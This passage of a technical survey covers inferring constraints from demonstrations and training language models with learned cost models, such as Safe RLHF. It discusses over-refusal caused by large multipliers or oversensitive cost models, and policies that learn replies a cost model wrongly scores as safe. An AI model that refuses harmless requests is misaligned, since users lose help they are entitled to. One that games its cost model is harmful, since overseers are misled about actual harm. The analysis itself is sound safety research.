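| None | 0.119 | 0.00002 | 2.13 |
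| Villages | 0.119 | 0.00002 | 2.13 |
| Tunnel | 0.953 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| Tunnel and villages | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Banning the tunnel makes the recordings more than 30,000 times as likely. Banning the villages as well raises the likelihood to 1, even though the drivers had little reason to go that way. Maximum likelihood alone therefore always favours banning everything the demonstrator didn't do, and a learner with that cost model could only repeat the recorded trips. So the method also needs a preference for few constraints.

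Scobee and Sastry add bans one at a time, each on a state, an action or some feature of the two, choosing the ban that removes the most predicted probability without ruling out any recorded trajectory. Finding the best combination of bans is NP-hard, but this greedy procedure always removes at least 63% as much probability as the best combination of the same size. It stops when the next ban would lower the KL divergence by no more than a threshold (0.1 in their main examples). Here the tunnel ban lowers it by 2.08 and the village ban would lower it by only 0.05, so the procedure bans the tunnel and stops.

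The answer depends on how reliably the designer assumes drivers choose the route with the highest reward. If the same rewards were scaled to 1, 0.8 and 0.5, the model would predict that drivers choose almost at random. Five identical trips would then be unlikely even with the tunnel banned, so the procedure would ban the villages too.

In a test on a 9-by-9 grid, agents travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. From 100 demonstrations, the method recovered bans on a feature, an action and states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because agents heading right would rarely have made that move. Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They learned a reward from walks without the obstacle, and the method then correctly inferred that there was an obstacle, but it also produced three spurious bans.

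### From a list of bans to a neural network

The greedy method needs a finite list of states and a known model of the environment. Anwar and colleagues replace the list with a neural network that can handle continuous states, and they need only a simulator. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the untrained network, a classifier ζ(s, a) that scores state-action pairs from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (permitted). A trajectory's score is the product of the outputs at all its steps.
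2. Train a policy to maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness, while a Lagrange multiplier keeps its expected cost (one minus ζ) below a small limit.
3. Run this policy and record its trajectories.
4. Move the classifier's parameters along the gradient of log ζ averaged over the demonstrations, minus the same gradient averaged over the learner's trajectories.
5. Repeat step 4 several times with the same trajectories, because training a new policy is slow. Weight each of the learner's steps by the new ζ divided by the old ζ, to correct for the trajectories being out of date.
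6. When the policies implied by the old and new classifiers differ too much in KL, return to step 2.

Step 4 raises ζ for what the demonstrator does and lowers it for what the learner does, so the two effects cancel wherever the demonstrator and learner behave alike. The classifier therefore learns to forbid high-reward behaviour that the demonstrator avoided. An extra term in the objective pulls ζ towards 1 everywhere, which favours few constraints.

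The weights in step 5 are approximate because an exact correction would multiply the ratios over the whole trajectory, and over hundreds of steps that product can become extremely large or shrink to almost zero. The approximation is reasonable while the classifier has changed little, which is why the early stopping in step 6 matters. When Anwar and colleagues removed either the weights or the early stopping, training got worse.

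One of the two formulas for early stopping is wrong. It bounds the KL of the old policy from the new one by twice the logarithm of the average trajectory weight. If the classifier halves the score of half the trajectories and leaves the rest unchanged, the average weight is 0.75 and the bound is −0.58 nats, but a KL divergence can't be negative (the true value is 0.06). The mistake probably does little harm, because the formula for the opposite direction equals the sum of the two divergences, so limiting it limits both.

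The published settings also differ from the theory, because they list both the bonus for randomness and the cost limit as zero. The theory requires the bonus, and it requires a cost limit slightly above zero because the network's output never quite reaches 1.

### Tests on simulated robots

Anwar and colleagues' simplest test was a grid world with a rectangular track, where the agent earned 3 points each time it moved onto a golden tile. The designer wanted the agent to drive laps, but an unconstrained agent repeatedly stepped on and off one golden tile. An agent trained with ICRL learned to drive laps from one demonstration of 200 steps.

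The experiments also used two simulated robots, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a four-legged Ant whose state has 113 numbers. Both earned reward for distance in any direction, and moving backwards was easier, but a hidden rule forbade positions below x = −3. With 10 demonstrations for HalfCheetah and 45 for Ant, ICRL matched the expert, as did a rival method based on imitation learning that adds the logarithm of a discriminator's output to the reward. A plain classifier, trained once to tell the expert's trajectories from an unconstrained agent's, did much worse.

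The differences were larger when the constraint learned from the Ant was applied to two other robots: a point-shaped robot with a new task, moving in a circle 10 units from the origin, and an Ant with two legs disabled. Only ICRL's constraint let these robots perform as well as an expert. With the rival methods' constraints, the robots never broke the rule but earned less reward than robots trained with no constraint at all, because those constraints banned too much. However, the rule in this test was a straight boundary that depends only on position, which is about the easiest kind to transfer.

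### Rules that nobody is tempted to break

The missed diagonal ban in the grid test reflects a general limit: a demonstrator's behaviour is evidence of a ban only if the banned action would have earned more reward. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) describes every cost function that would explain a demonstrator's behaviour with as few forbidden actions as possible. If the demonstrator never takes an action that would have earned more reward, that action must have a higher cost than the demonstrator's own. If the action would have earned the same or less, a ban isn't needed to explain the behaviour, so the action stays permitted.

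This is a problem if the reward changes. Suppose the villages are also closed to fuel lorries, but the cost model has learned only the tunnel ban. If a new customer raises the reward for the village route to 12, the learner will take that route, and the cost model will predict zero cost.

Behaviour also doesn't show how bad a violation is. For rules that allow no violations, Yue and colleagues' formula lets the cost of a forbidden action be any positive multiple of the extra reward it would bring. A lorry driver who avoids the tunnel behaves the same way whether the penalty is a small fine or an explosion. A designer who wants to trade off one kind of violation against another needs some other source for the costs, such as human labels.

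More recordings can provide evidence about unattractive options, but only if the demonstrator sometimes makes mistakes. Under the model, 4.7% of trips would go through the villages if only the tunnel were banned. Five trips that all avoid the villages are therefore weak evidence of a second ban. The chance of a hundred trips all avoiding them is only 0.8%, so that record would suggest that the villages are banned too. But if the drivers make fewer mistakes than modelled, they would avoid this slow route even if it were allowed, and the inference fails.

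A designer can also choose demonstrations for what they would reveal about an unknown constraint. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) takes this approach and tests it on a simulated quadcopter and a real seven-joint robot arm. Demonstrations of several tasks also help reveal the constraint, because different tasks create incentives for different violations.

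When several rules fit the recordings, the designer has to decide how cautious to be. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) describes confidence-aware methods, which look for a constraint that has a chosen probability of being at least as strict as the true one. In the lorry example, suppose the designer initially considers a tunnel ban alone and a ban on both routes equally likely. After five trips, the chance that both routes are closed is 1/(1 + 0.78), or 56%. A designer who wants 95% confidence would therefore have to ban the route through the villages too, while the preference for few constraints leaves it open.

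### How much data the inference needs

Yue and colleagues also bound how much the inferred cost is affected by errors in estimating the environment's dynamics and the demonstrator's policy from data. Both kinds of error distort the estimate of how much extra reward a forbidden action would have brought. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound multiplies these errors by almost 200.

In the worst case, the error in the learned cost is also inversely proportional to the smallest extra reward that the demonstrator passed up. If the tunnel were worth 8.2 instead of 10, its advantage over the ring road would be 0.2 instead of 2, and the same error in estimating that advantage could produce ten times the error in the cost. Sampling errors usually shrink with the square root of the number of samples, so offsetting this increase would take about a hundred times as much data.

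The paper proposes two exploration strategies to reduce these errors, and it bounds the number of samples each needs. One explores wherever the error bound is largest. The other considers only policies that could still be the best, and in the experiments it did much better than other exploration strategies. The theory mainly covers problems with finitely many states and actions.

### Forbidden states and points of no return

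Even with perfect data, the inferred rule may not be the one the demonstrator had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes states where failure has already happened from states where it can no longer be avoided. If failure means touching a tree, a car speeding towards the tree from two metres away is not yet in the failure set, but it can no longer avoid entering it. The backward reachable tube is the set of all states from which failure is inevitable.

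A safe demonstrator never enters the failure set or the tube of states from which failure is unavoidable. Qadri and colleagues prove that the constraints "never hit the tree" and "never get into a position where you must hit the tree" have exactly the same optimal policies, so demonstrations can't be used to determine which constraint the demonstrator followed. A classifier that compares the demonstrator's states with an unconstrained learner's will mark every state that only the learner visits as unsafe. Under ideal conditions, these are exactly the states in the tube. One condition is that the demonstrations cover every safe state. Otherwise, the classifier also marks safe states that the demonstrator never visited.

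The tube depends on the vehicle. At 20 metres per second, a lorry that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop, and a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25. A constraint learned from lorry drivers forbids driving towards a wall at that speed when it is less than 50 metres away, so a car that obeys it will brake much earlier than it needs to.

Whether the constraint transfers from the car to the lorry depends on how the designer uses it. A lorry policy trained to keep its total cost low over a whole trip would learn to brake earlier, because it would otherwise end up in a forbidden state. A filter that checks only the next moment would let the lorry get within 25 metres at full speed, by which point it can no longer stop.

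Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle, with about 200 combinations of start and goal. They gave one version strong steering and speed control and another about half as much. The inferred constraint roughly matched the tube in both cases and was larger for the less agile car. An agile vehicle can turn or stop almost at once, so its tube is hardly bigger than the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues say that agile systems are common in this literature, which would explain why people thought these methods recovered the failure set. As a possible remedy, they suggest learning constraints from several vehicles with different dynamics and keeping only the states inferred to be unsafe for all of them.

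Learning the tube is an advantage for a designer who will use the same vehicle, because a safety filter depends on where failure becomes inevitable, and this is hard to compute. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) builds such a filter from a learned constraint. A control barrier function B(x) is positive in a region where the system can stay safe and negative outside it. At each moment, the filter considers only actions that keep B from falling too fast, and picks the one closest to the ordinary controller's choice. The permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero at the edge of the region, so the system can approach the edge but not cross it.

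Yang and Sibai infer a constraint from demonstrations, use it to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, and train a neural network on these labels to serve as the barrier function B. The method requires the system's dynamics and a controller that can already do the task. The table compares the learned barrier function with one trained on the true labels.

| System | Collisions, inferred labels | Collisions, true labels | Success, inferred labels | Success, true labels |
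|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D robot | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car at constant speed | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

Yang and Sibai call the two comparable, which is fair for the simpler systems but not for the quadrotor. A slower version of the training, which updates the barrier function in every round, reduced the quadrotor's collision rate to 9.3%. With two earlier methods for learning barrier functions from demonstrations, it crashed in at least 65% of trials. The results also depend heavily on the threshold score above which a state counts as unsafe. Yang and Sibai suggest choosing this threshold by trial on validation data, but measuring collisions requires knowing the failure set, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

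### Learning without unsafe data

In ICRL, the learner discovers what to avoid by violating the constraint, which is acceptable only in a simulator. Offline methods learn from recordings alone, but the leading one, ICSDICE, also needs recordings of agents that may have violated the constraint. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes a method that uses only safe demonstrations and generates hypothetical violations.

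The method trains a model of the dynamics on the demonstrations, then adds random noise to the actions in short stretches of a demonstration. The model predicts where the altered actions would have led and how much reward they would have earned, including an estimate of the reward after the stretch ends. If an altered stretch earns more than the original, the cost model learns to mark it as forbidden. This inference is sound if the demonstrator is optimal and the predictions are right, because an optimal demonstrator would already have made any permitted change that increased reward.

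The argument shows only that at least one step in the altered stretch breaks the rule. The training objective raises the average cost over the whole stretch, so it can also raise the cost of harmless steps. Zhang and colleagues report that most of the marked states were in fact forbidden. A second part of the objective uses the demonstrations directly. It requires the cost model to rule out any small change to a demonstrated action that would increase reward.

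In four simulated mazes, they compared each method's map of the forbidden area with the true one, dividing the overlap by the total area that either map marked. Their method scored 0.71 on average and ICSDICE 0.43. In the maze with a single obstacle, a planner using their learned map spent 4.2% of its time in the forbidden area, compared with 17.4% for ICSDICE and 1.8% with the true map.

The next experiment used five robot tasks from the ICSDICE benchmark. The cost model learned from 50,000 recorded steps, all safe, while ICSDICE had another 200,000 from other policies. Violations were 35% to 97% lower than with ICSDICE across the five tasks. On one Ant task, there were 2.8 violations per 1,000 steps, compared with 87.5 for ICSDICE, though the ICSDICE figure varied enormously between runs. The policies seem to have been trained on the larger dataset, after the cost model had filtered out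 the steps it classified as unsafe. So the method doesn't need unsafe data to learn the cost model, but this experiment doesn't show that the whole process can work without it.

If the designer knows the form of the rule, learning it takes much less data. For robots that must stay on one side of a wall, Zhang and colleagues estimated the wall's position from a single demonstration. Their estimate was −2.98 for HalfCheetah, where the true position was −3, and −2.05 for the Ant. They link the Ant's larger error to demonstrations that were further from optimal.

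### Demonstrators who break rules or have other reasons

Scobee and Sastry's method requires every demonstration to obey the rule. Suppose the designer records 100 trips, of which 99 use the ring road and one uses the tunnel. Without a tunnel ban, the model predicts that 88% of drivers would take the tunnel, so the 99 ring-road trips are overwhelming evidence that something is keeping drivers out of it. But a ban would make the one tunnel trip impossible, so the likelihood of the recordings under a ban is zero and the method rejects the ban.

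A classifier with continuous outputs works better. Under the same model, the best fit gives the tunnel a score of about 0.001, so its cost is close to 1. But the fitted policy also takes the tunnel on 1% of trips, because it reproduces the violations in the recordings. If most drivers slightly exceed the speed limit, the method will learn their usual speed as the limit, and if everyone breaks a rule, the method can't infer from behaviour alone that the rule exists.

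The opposite mistake is to infer a rule where there is none. The drivers may avoid the tunnel because they don't know about it or dislike driving underground. Any habit that reduces their reward looks like obedience to a rule. In the background section's lion example, a cost model can ignore habits unrelated to lions only if they don't reduce the reward.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) addresses part of this problem. According to the paper, earlier methods assume a single type of demonstrator with a known reward. Its method groups the recordings, learns separate reward weights for each group and infers constraints that all the groups share. If some drivers care about time and others about fuel, and neither group ever takes the tunnel, a ban becomes a more plausible explanation than a shared dislike.

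Another approach, by David Lindner and colleagues, doesn't use reward. As Qadri and colleagues describe it, the method collects safe but not necessarily optimal demonstrations of several tasks and restricts the learner to mixtures of them. Expected cost is a weighted sum of occupancies, so if each demonstrator stays within the cost limit, any policy whose occupancy measure is an average of theirs does too.

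### Safe behaviour without a cost model

A designer who wants a safe policy may not need to know the rule the demonstrator follows. In *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025) return to a distance limit. Their algorithm, SCOPIL, maximises reward while using a Lagrange multiplier to limit the forward KL divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the learned one. This limit only weakly discourages new actions, but they can estimate the divergence from recordings without knowing the demonstrator's action probabilities.

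One test of SCOPIL used a game in which the player tilts a board to roll a marble into a hole while avoiding a circle and a line. After training on 40 recorded games, SCOPIL averaged 0.087 violations per game. ICRL averaged 1.54, despite eight times as many training steps, and an agent trained without the rules averaged 1.99. ICRL did worst at the circle. Some demonstrations passed it on the left and others on the right, and the classifier apparently treated the space between the two routes as permitted too.

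The demonstrations were not perfectly safe, because one of the 40 games began with the marble already in a forbidden place. In a harder version with seven circles and two lines, the demonstrations contained two violations in 40 games, but SCOPIL averaged 1.71 per game. So a learner that stays close, on average, to a nearly safe demonstrator can still be much less safe than the demonstrator.

Their later algorithm, SafeQIL, trains a discriminator to detect whether a state resembles those in the demonstrations. In familiar states, the critic learns from the task reward. In unfamiliar ones, a penalty replaces the reward, and the critic's estimate can't rise much above the value of a similar demonstrated state. The learner therefore has little to gain from an unfamiliar shortcut, and if it leaves the familiar states, it does better by returning to them. Like the discriminator in ORPO, this one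 measures unfamiliarity rather than violations of the rule.

Papadopoulos and Vouros compared SafeQIL with ICRL and VICRL on four simulated tasks, using 40 human demonstrations of each task. VICRL learns a probability distribution over possible constraints, and comes from a 2023 paper by Guiliang Liu and colleagues that also introduced a benchmark for the field. The table gives average reward, then average cost, per episode. Papadopoulos and Vouros ran ICRL with two sets of training parameters, and the table shows whichever result had the lower cost.

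| Task | Human | SafeQIL | ICRL | VICRL | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 11.4 / 0 | 5.3 / 34 | −0.5 / 43 | 21.9 / 63 | 27.5 / 49 |
| Circle within boundaries | 24.3 / 0 | 27.1 / 29 | 8.2 / 34 | 26.3 / 5 | 58.8 / 392 |
| Press buttons with a car | 14.1 / 0 | −3.8 / 70 | −15.8 / 146 | −14.1 / 35 | 19.5 / 299 |
| Push a box with a car | 7.5 / 0 | −0.6 / 57 | 1.2 / 179 | −9.1 / 56 | 1.5 / 245 |

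VICRL did very well on the circle task, where the rule is a simple boundary, much like the wall in Anwar and colleagues' tests. With many small hazards, it either broke the rules as often as an unconstrained agent or became so cautious that it failed the task. SafeQIL was more consistent, but it also failed to earn a positive reward in either car task.

The human demonstrators never broke a rule. On three of the four tasks, they earned more than SafeQIL, and no method came close to matching them. Each result is an average of only three training runs, and some results varied widely between runs. On the goal task, removing the cap on the value of unfamiliar states lowered SafeQIL's average cost from 34 to 29, but the cost then varied five times as much between runs.

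## Learning a cost model from labelled violations

Demonstrations reveal little about rules that nobody is tempted to break, or about how bad a violation would be. People who see examples of bad behaviour can judge directly whether a rule was broken and how serious the violation is. Collecting such examples is practical for language models, because a harmful reply does no damage if it never reaches users. Most work of this kind builds on *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which trained a chatbot to be as helpful as possible within a limit on harm.

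### From labels to a cost limit

The procedure is a loop, which Dai and colleagues ran three times:

1. Sample three to six replies to each prompt from the current model.
2. Have annotators mark each reply as safe or harmful. A reply is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violations. The annotators then rank pairs of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm.
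3. Train a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harm rankings and labels.
4. Choose a cost limit.
5. Train the language model on both scores, with a Lagrange multiplier enforcing the limit.
6. Return to step 1 with the new model, adding prompts that researchers have found to provoke harmful replies.

Annotators can rank responses more easily when they judge helpfulness and safety separately. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer follows the instruction better but a refusal is safer, so a single ranking forces each annotator to decide which matters more. Annotators agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% for a single overall ranking. They still often disagree on the labels used to train the cost model.

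For a pair in which annotators judged reply y₁ more harmful than y₂, the cost model C minimises

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and s is +1 for a harmful reply and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to learn scores from comparisons, and it gives the more harmful reply the higher cost. The other two push harmful replies above zero and safe ones below. If the harmful reply has a cost of 2 and the safe one −1, the loss is 0.49. If the costs are the other way round, it is 6.49.

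The label terms make zero the boundary between safe and harmful replies, which gives the designer a natural place to set the limit. Without them, adding 100 to every cost would leave the loss unchanged, so a cost of zero would have no particular meaning. Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to stay below zero, but that is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two.

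### Why the baseline still matters

Safe RLHF also keeps a KL penalty towards the model that started the round. Dai and colleagues add half of it to the reward and half to the cost, then divide the total by 1 + λ. Each reply's score works out as

(r − λC)/(1 + λ) − (β/2) log(π/π_B)

with β = 0.1. The weights on reward and cost always add up to 1, so the KL penalty keeps its strength however large λ becomes. With the plain penalised reward r − λC, a large multiplier would have swamped it.

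As with a reward model, the penalty is needed because the cost model has seen only certain kinds of reply. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, make the assumption explicit in part of their analysis: the cost model's mean squared error is at most ε on the baseline's replies, with no promise about other replies. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as for correlated rewards, the learned policy's true average cost can then exceed the predicted one by at most

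√(ε(1 + χ²))

where χ² is the policy's chi-squared divergence from the baseline. In the three-action example, the faulty cost model was wrong by 1 about an action that the baseline took 1% of the time, so ε was 0.01. The policy that always took this action had a χ² of 99. The bound is therefore √(0.01 × 100) = 1, which is exactly how wrong the prediction was. A small error on the baseline's behaviour is reassuring only for policies that stay close to it.

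Collecting new data each round also makes it safer to move the baseline. Each round of Safe RLHF uses the previous round's model as its new baseline, but also trains a new cost model on fresh replies. The cost model classified 95.6% of test replies correctly in the first round and about 85% in the next two, apparently because the new prompts were harder to judge.

The obvious experiment is to remove each restraint in turn. Dai and colleagues came close to removing the cost model when they trained on a single overall ranking with ordinary RLHF, which keeps the KL penalty. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. Their other ablations concern the cost model and the multiplier. There seems to be no published run that keeps the cost limit but drops the KL penalty. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback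 with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, also keep both restraints and add a statistical safety test on held-out prompts.

### What three rounds achieved

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model with little safety training. Human annotators marked 53.08% of its replies to their evaluation prompts as harmful. After three rounds of training, the share fell to 2.45%. The gains in human ratings correspond to the final model beating Alpaca-7B in about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

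They also tried replacing the multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Low weights reduced harmlessness, and high weights reduced helpfulness. Even the best weights, 1 and 2, did worse than the multiplier.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because Alpaca was easy to improve and the tests covered only single replies. But Safe RLHF remains a strong baseline for newer methods, and it came first in at least one 2026 comparison.

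### A fixed penalty that switches off

Pandit and colleagues replace the multiplier with a fixed weight λ and maximise

J_R(π) − λ · max(J_C(π) − d, 0)

where d is the cost limit. Unlike the fixed weights that Dai and colleagues tried, this penalty disappears once the average cost is within the limit. The weight only has to exceed the value at which a multiplier would have settled. In the three-action example that value was 1, so any larger weight gives the same best policy, with 1% harm.

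According to their theorem, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if the penalty weight λ is at least R_max/ε, where rewards lie between −R_max and R_max. This minimum weight is too small by a factor of two. Suppose a safe reply has a reward of −1 and a cost of 0, a harmful reply has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, the limit is 0 and ε is 0.6. The minimum weight is then 1.67. Switching to the harmful reply gains 2 in reward for a penalty of 1.67, so the best policy always does harm and exceeds the limit by 1. The proof works only if the best safe policy has a non-negative reward; otherwise the designer needs to double the weight. Like the multiplier, the penalty controls only the average predicted cost.

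In the experiments, a weight of 30 brought every reply below the harm threshold, even for jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety training), but it also made many replies much less helpful. The formula doesn't predict the loss of helpfulness, because the best policy is the same for every sufficiently large weight. The loss probably comes from how training approaches the limit.

Pandit and colleagues also train their cost model differently, on 2,500 replies labelled safe or harmful, without comparisons. They argue that in Safe RLHF, k replies produce k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so the comparisons can push a safe reply's cost above zero. However, the loss as Dai and colleagues print it includes both replies' labels in every comparison, so the number of label terms grows as fast as the number of comparisons. In Pandit and colleagues' example, where a very safe reply has a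 cost of −0.9, the best-fitting cost for a slightly less safe reply under this loss is −0.45, not the positive number they calculate.

Dai and colleagues found that a cost model trained purely as a classifier reduced harm much less than their own. Neither this result nor that of Pandit and colleagues is conclusive. Pandit and colleagues changed the labelled data, the cost model and the penalty together, and they leave separating the effects to future work.

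### Doing without the training loop

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy without a cost model. If the designer bans every unsafe reply, the best policy under a KL penalty is the usual exponential formula with the unsafe replies removed. *SafeDPO* derives an equivalent training objective for ranked pairs, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which treats β log(π/π_B) as the reward. According to *BSO* (2026), SafeDPO reverses the ranking of any pair in which annotators preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one. It also adds a margin to pairs with one safe and one unsafe reply, which *BSO* calls a heuristic because it doesn't follow from the objective. The method is simple, but the designer has no cost limit to adjust and no predicted cost to monitor.

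LARA (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*) leaves the language model unchanged. Its best-performing version is best-of-N, which samples 20 replies and returns the one with the highest r − λC. To choose λ, Chittepu and colleagues collect 20 baseline replies to each of 2,000 prompts. The exponential formula, with r − λC as the reward, gives the best policy for any λ, so they can estimate that policy's average cost by reweighting these replies. The average cost never rises as λ increases, so a binary search finds the smallest λ that meets the cost limit.

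A larger λ also indicates that the baseline leaves less room to lower the cost. With Llama-3.2-3B, a limit of −4 required a λ of 0.6, a limit of −4.25 required 1.7, and a limit of −4.5 required 17.4. No λ could meet a limit of −5, because the baseline didn't produce enough low-cost replies. These limits have no absolute meaning, because this cost model learns only from comparisons, and the limit chosen for a Qwen model was 0.8.

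LARA has a built-in limit on its distance from the baseline because it picks one of 20 replies. This can make any reply at most 20 times as likely as it was under the baseline, so 1 + χ² is at most 20. By the bound above, the error in the average predicted cost is at most √20 (about 4.5) times the cost model's root-mean-square error on the baseline.

Chittepu and colleagues compared the methods on 1,024 test prompts. Choosing replies by reward alone produced highly harmful replies, as measured by a separate cost model. LARA with its calibrated λ gave more helpful replies than SafeDPO at a similar level of harm. Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness.

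### Labels for robots and driving

The same approach works for control tasks if people compare whole runs instead of replies. However, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that a cost model trained with the Safe RLHF loss can rank and classify every run correctly but still get the average cost wrong.

Suppose the true limit on average cost is 20. Nine runs cost 10 each, and one run, in which a robot gets stuck among obstacles, costs 200. The true average is 29, which breaks the limit. A learned model might give the nine safe runs a cost of −1 and the bad run a cost of 5. It ranks and labels the runs correctly, but its average cost is −0.4, so the policy would wrongly pass a limit of zero.

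Their remedy is a "dead zone". The loss pushes the cost of unsafe runs above a positive number δ instead of just above zero, so each violation adds more to the average cost. While training the policy, they label small batches of new runs and adjust δ to bring the predicted share of unsafe runs closer to the labelled share. The table shows average reward, then average true cost, for three simulated navigation tasks.

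| Task (cost limit) | True costs known | Dead zone | Safe RLHF loss | Binary cost (RLSF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal (20) | 23.5 / 20.7 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 24.3 / 27.0 | 5.8 / 8.2 |
| Push a box (35) | 4.8 / 36.2 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 4.1 / 41.9 | 1.1 / 20.1 |
| Press buttons (40) | 9.0 / 38.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 | 9.0 / 50.8 | −2.0 / 4.3 |

With the Safe RLHF loss, training settled on a policy that appeared to satisfy the learned constraint, but its true cost was 20% to 35% over the limit. RLSF, an earlier method that learns a binary cost, produced policies so cautious that they barely did the tasks. Training with the dead zone also met the limits in two driving tasks, a blocked road and a lane change.

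Without labelling new runs, the dead-zone method had a cost of 22.7 on the goal task, above the limit. δ also needs tuning, since 0.1 was too small to help much and 2 made the agent overcautious. The dead zone makes violations count for more in general, but it doesn't distinguish a scrape from a serious crash. Li and colleagues also assume that the labels contain no mistakes, which is doubtful given the agreement rates in Safe RLHF.

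Sometimes a machine can supply the labels, for example when a bumper sensor records a collision. The harder problem is to recognise danger before the collision, and a cost critic does this. The designer trains it on recorded steps so that its prediction for each action matches the cost of that action plus γ times its prediction for the next one. With γ = 0.9, an action that causes a collision gets a value of 1, the action before it 0.9, and the action ten steps earlier 0.35. The policy can then learn to avoid actions with high predicted cost, or a filter can block them. (Safe RLHF needs such a critic as well, because the cost model scores only the finished reply.)

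A critic's predictions depend on the policy that produced its training data. If the recorded drivers always braked after drifting towards the edge of the road, the critic will rate drifting as safe, but a learner that drifts and doesn't brake will crash. The critic therefore needs recordings of the learner too. Violations are also rare in ordinary logs. At one collision per 10,000 steps, a log of 100,000 steps contains about ten, which is very little to learn from. Collecting more means letting the agent crash, which is easiest in a simulator.

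*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses the related problem of harm during data collection for language models. It requires every policy run during training to meet the harm limits, including those run only to gather feedback.

### When predicted cost falls but harm does not

A policy trained to lower its predicted cost will also learn to produce replies that the cost model wrongly scores as safe. The designer can't detect these errors from the predicted cost, so they need a judge that wasn't used in training.

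Pandit and colleagues' model seems to improve on Safe RLHF much less when measured by human judgments than by their cost model. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, the cost model classified 106 of their model's replies as safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's, but they had trained their model against that same cost model. When people compared the two models on 1,172 prompts, they judged the new model's reply less harmful 677 times and more harmful 455 times. The two tests used different prompts, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

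LARA's evaluation is harder to interpret. Changing λ clearly affected the scores from the separate cost model, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings of harmlessness barely changed. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models. GPT-4o-mini may well have been rating general quality in both cases. But the same pattern would appear if the cost models were measuring something other than harm, and only human labels could distinguish the two explanations.

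The designer can have people label a sample of new replies in every round and plot the share they find harmful next to the predicted cost. If the predicted cost keeps falling but the harmful share doesn't, further training will probably make matters worse until the cost model has learned from the new replies.

### An unstable multiplier and a policy that refuses

Multipliers tend to overshoot, and the printed rule in Safe RLHF could make this worse. After each update,

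ln λ ← ln λ + α λ (average cost − limit)

where α was 0.04 in the later rounds. The change in ln λ is proportional to λ itself, so a small multiplier hardly moves. If the average cost stays 1 above the limit, λ takes about 2,500 updates to rise from 0.01 to 1, then fewer than 30 to pass 1,000. At that point, a single update with the cost 1 below the limit would multiply λ by e^(−40), which is practically zero. Dai and colleagues started λ at 0.5 or 1 and smoothed the cost over several updates, which presumably kept it out of these extremes. Anyone reusing the rule should probably set upper and lower bounds on λ.

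A very large λ also leads to refusals. At λ = 1,000, helpfulness has a weight of 0.1% in the Safe RLHF score, so training barely rewards helpful answers. The signs of this problem are a predicted cost far below the limit, a falling reward and more refusals of harmless requests. The first two would have appeared in the logs for RLSF in the button task, where the reward was −2.0 and the true cost was 4.3 against a limit of 40.

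An oversensitive cost model can cause refusals even when λ is stable. Pandit and colleagues scored 1,000 replies from Safe RLHF with the older cost model and their own. The older model rated only 94 as safe, while theirs rated 786 as safe, of which human experts confirmed 714. The older model had therefore flagged at least 620 safe replies, including one that told a novelist to call a locksmith instead of explaining how to pick a lock. This result is surprising because Dai and colleagues' final model mostly produced replies that their cost models scored as safe, so the prompts or the scoring may have differed. A simple check for unnecessary refusals is to test the policy on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, as the XSTest benchmark does.

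### Rare, severe harm within an average limit

Safe RLHF limits the average cost of replies, and costs can be negative, so very safe replies can offset harmful ones. For example, nine replies with a cost of −6 and one with a cost of 20 average −3.4, which meets a limit of −3. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Counting only the part of each cost above zero would prevent it, because all negative costs would then count as zero.

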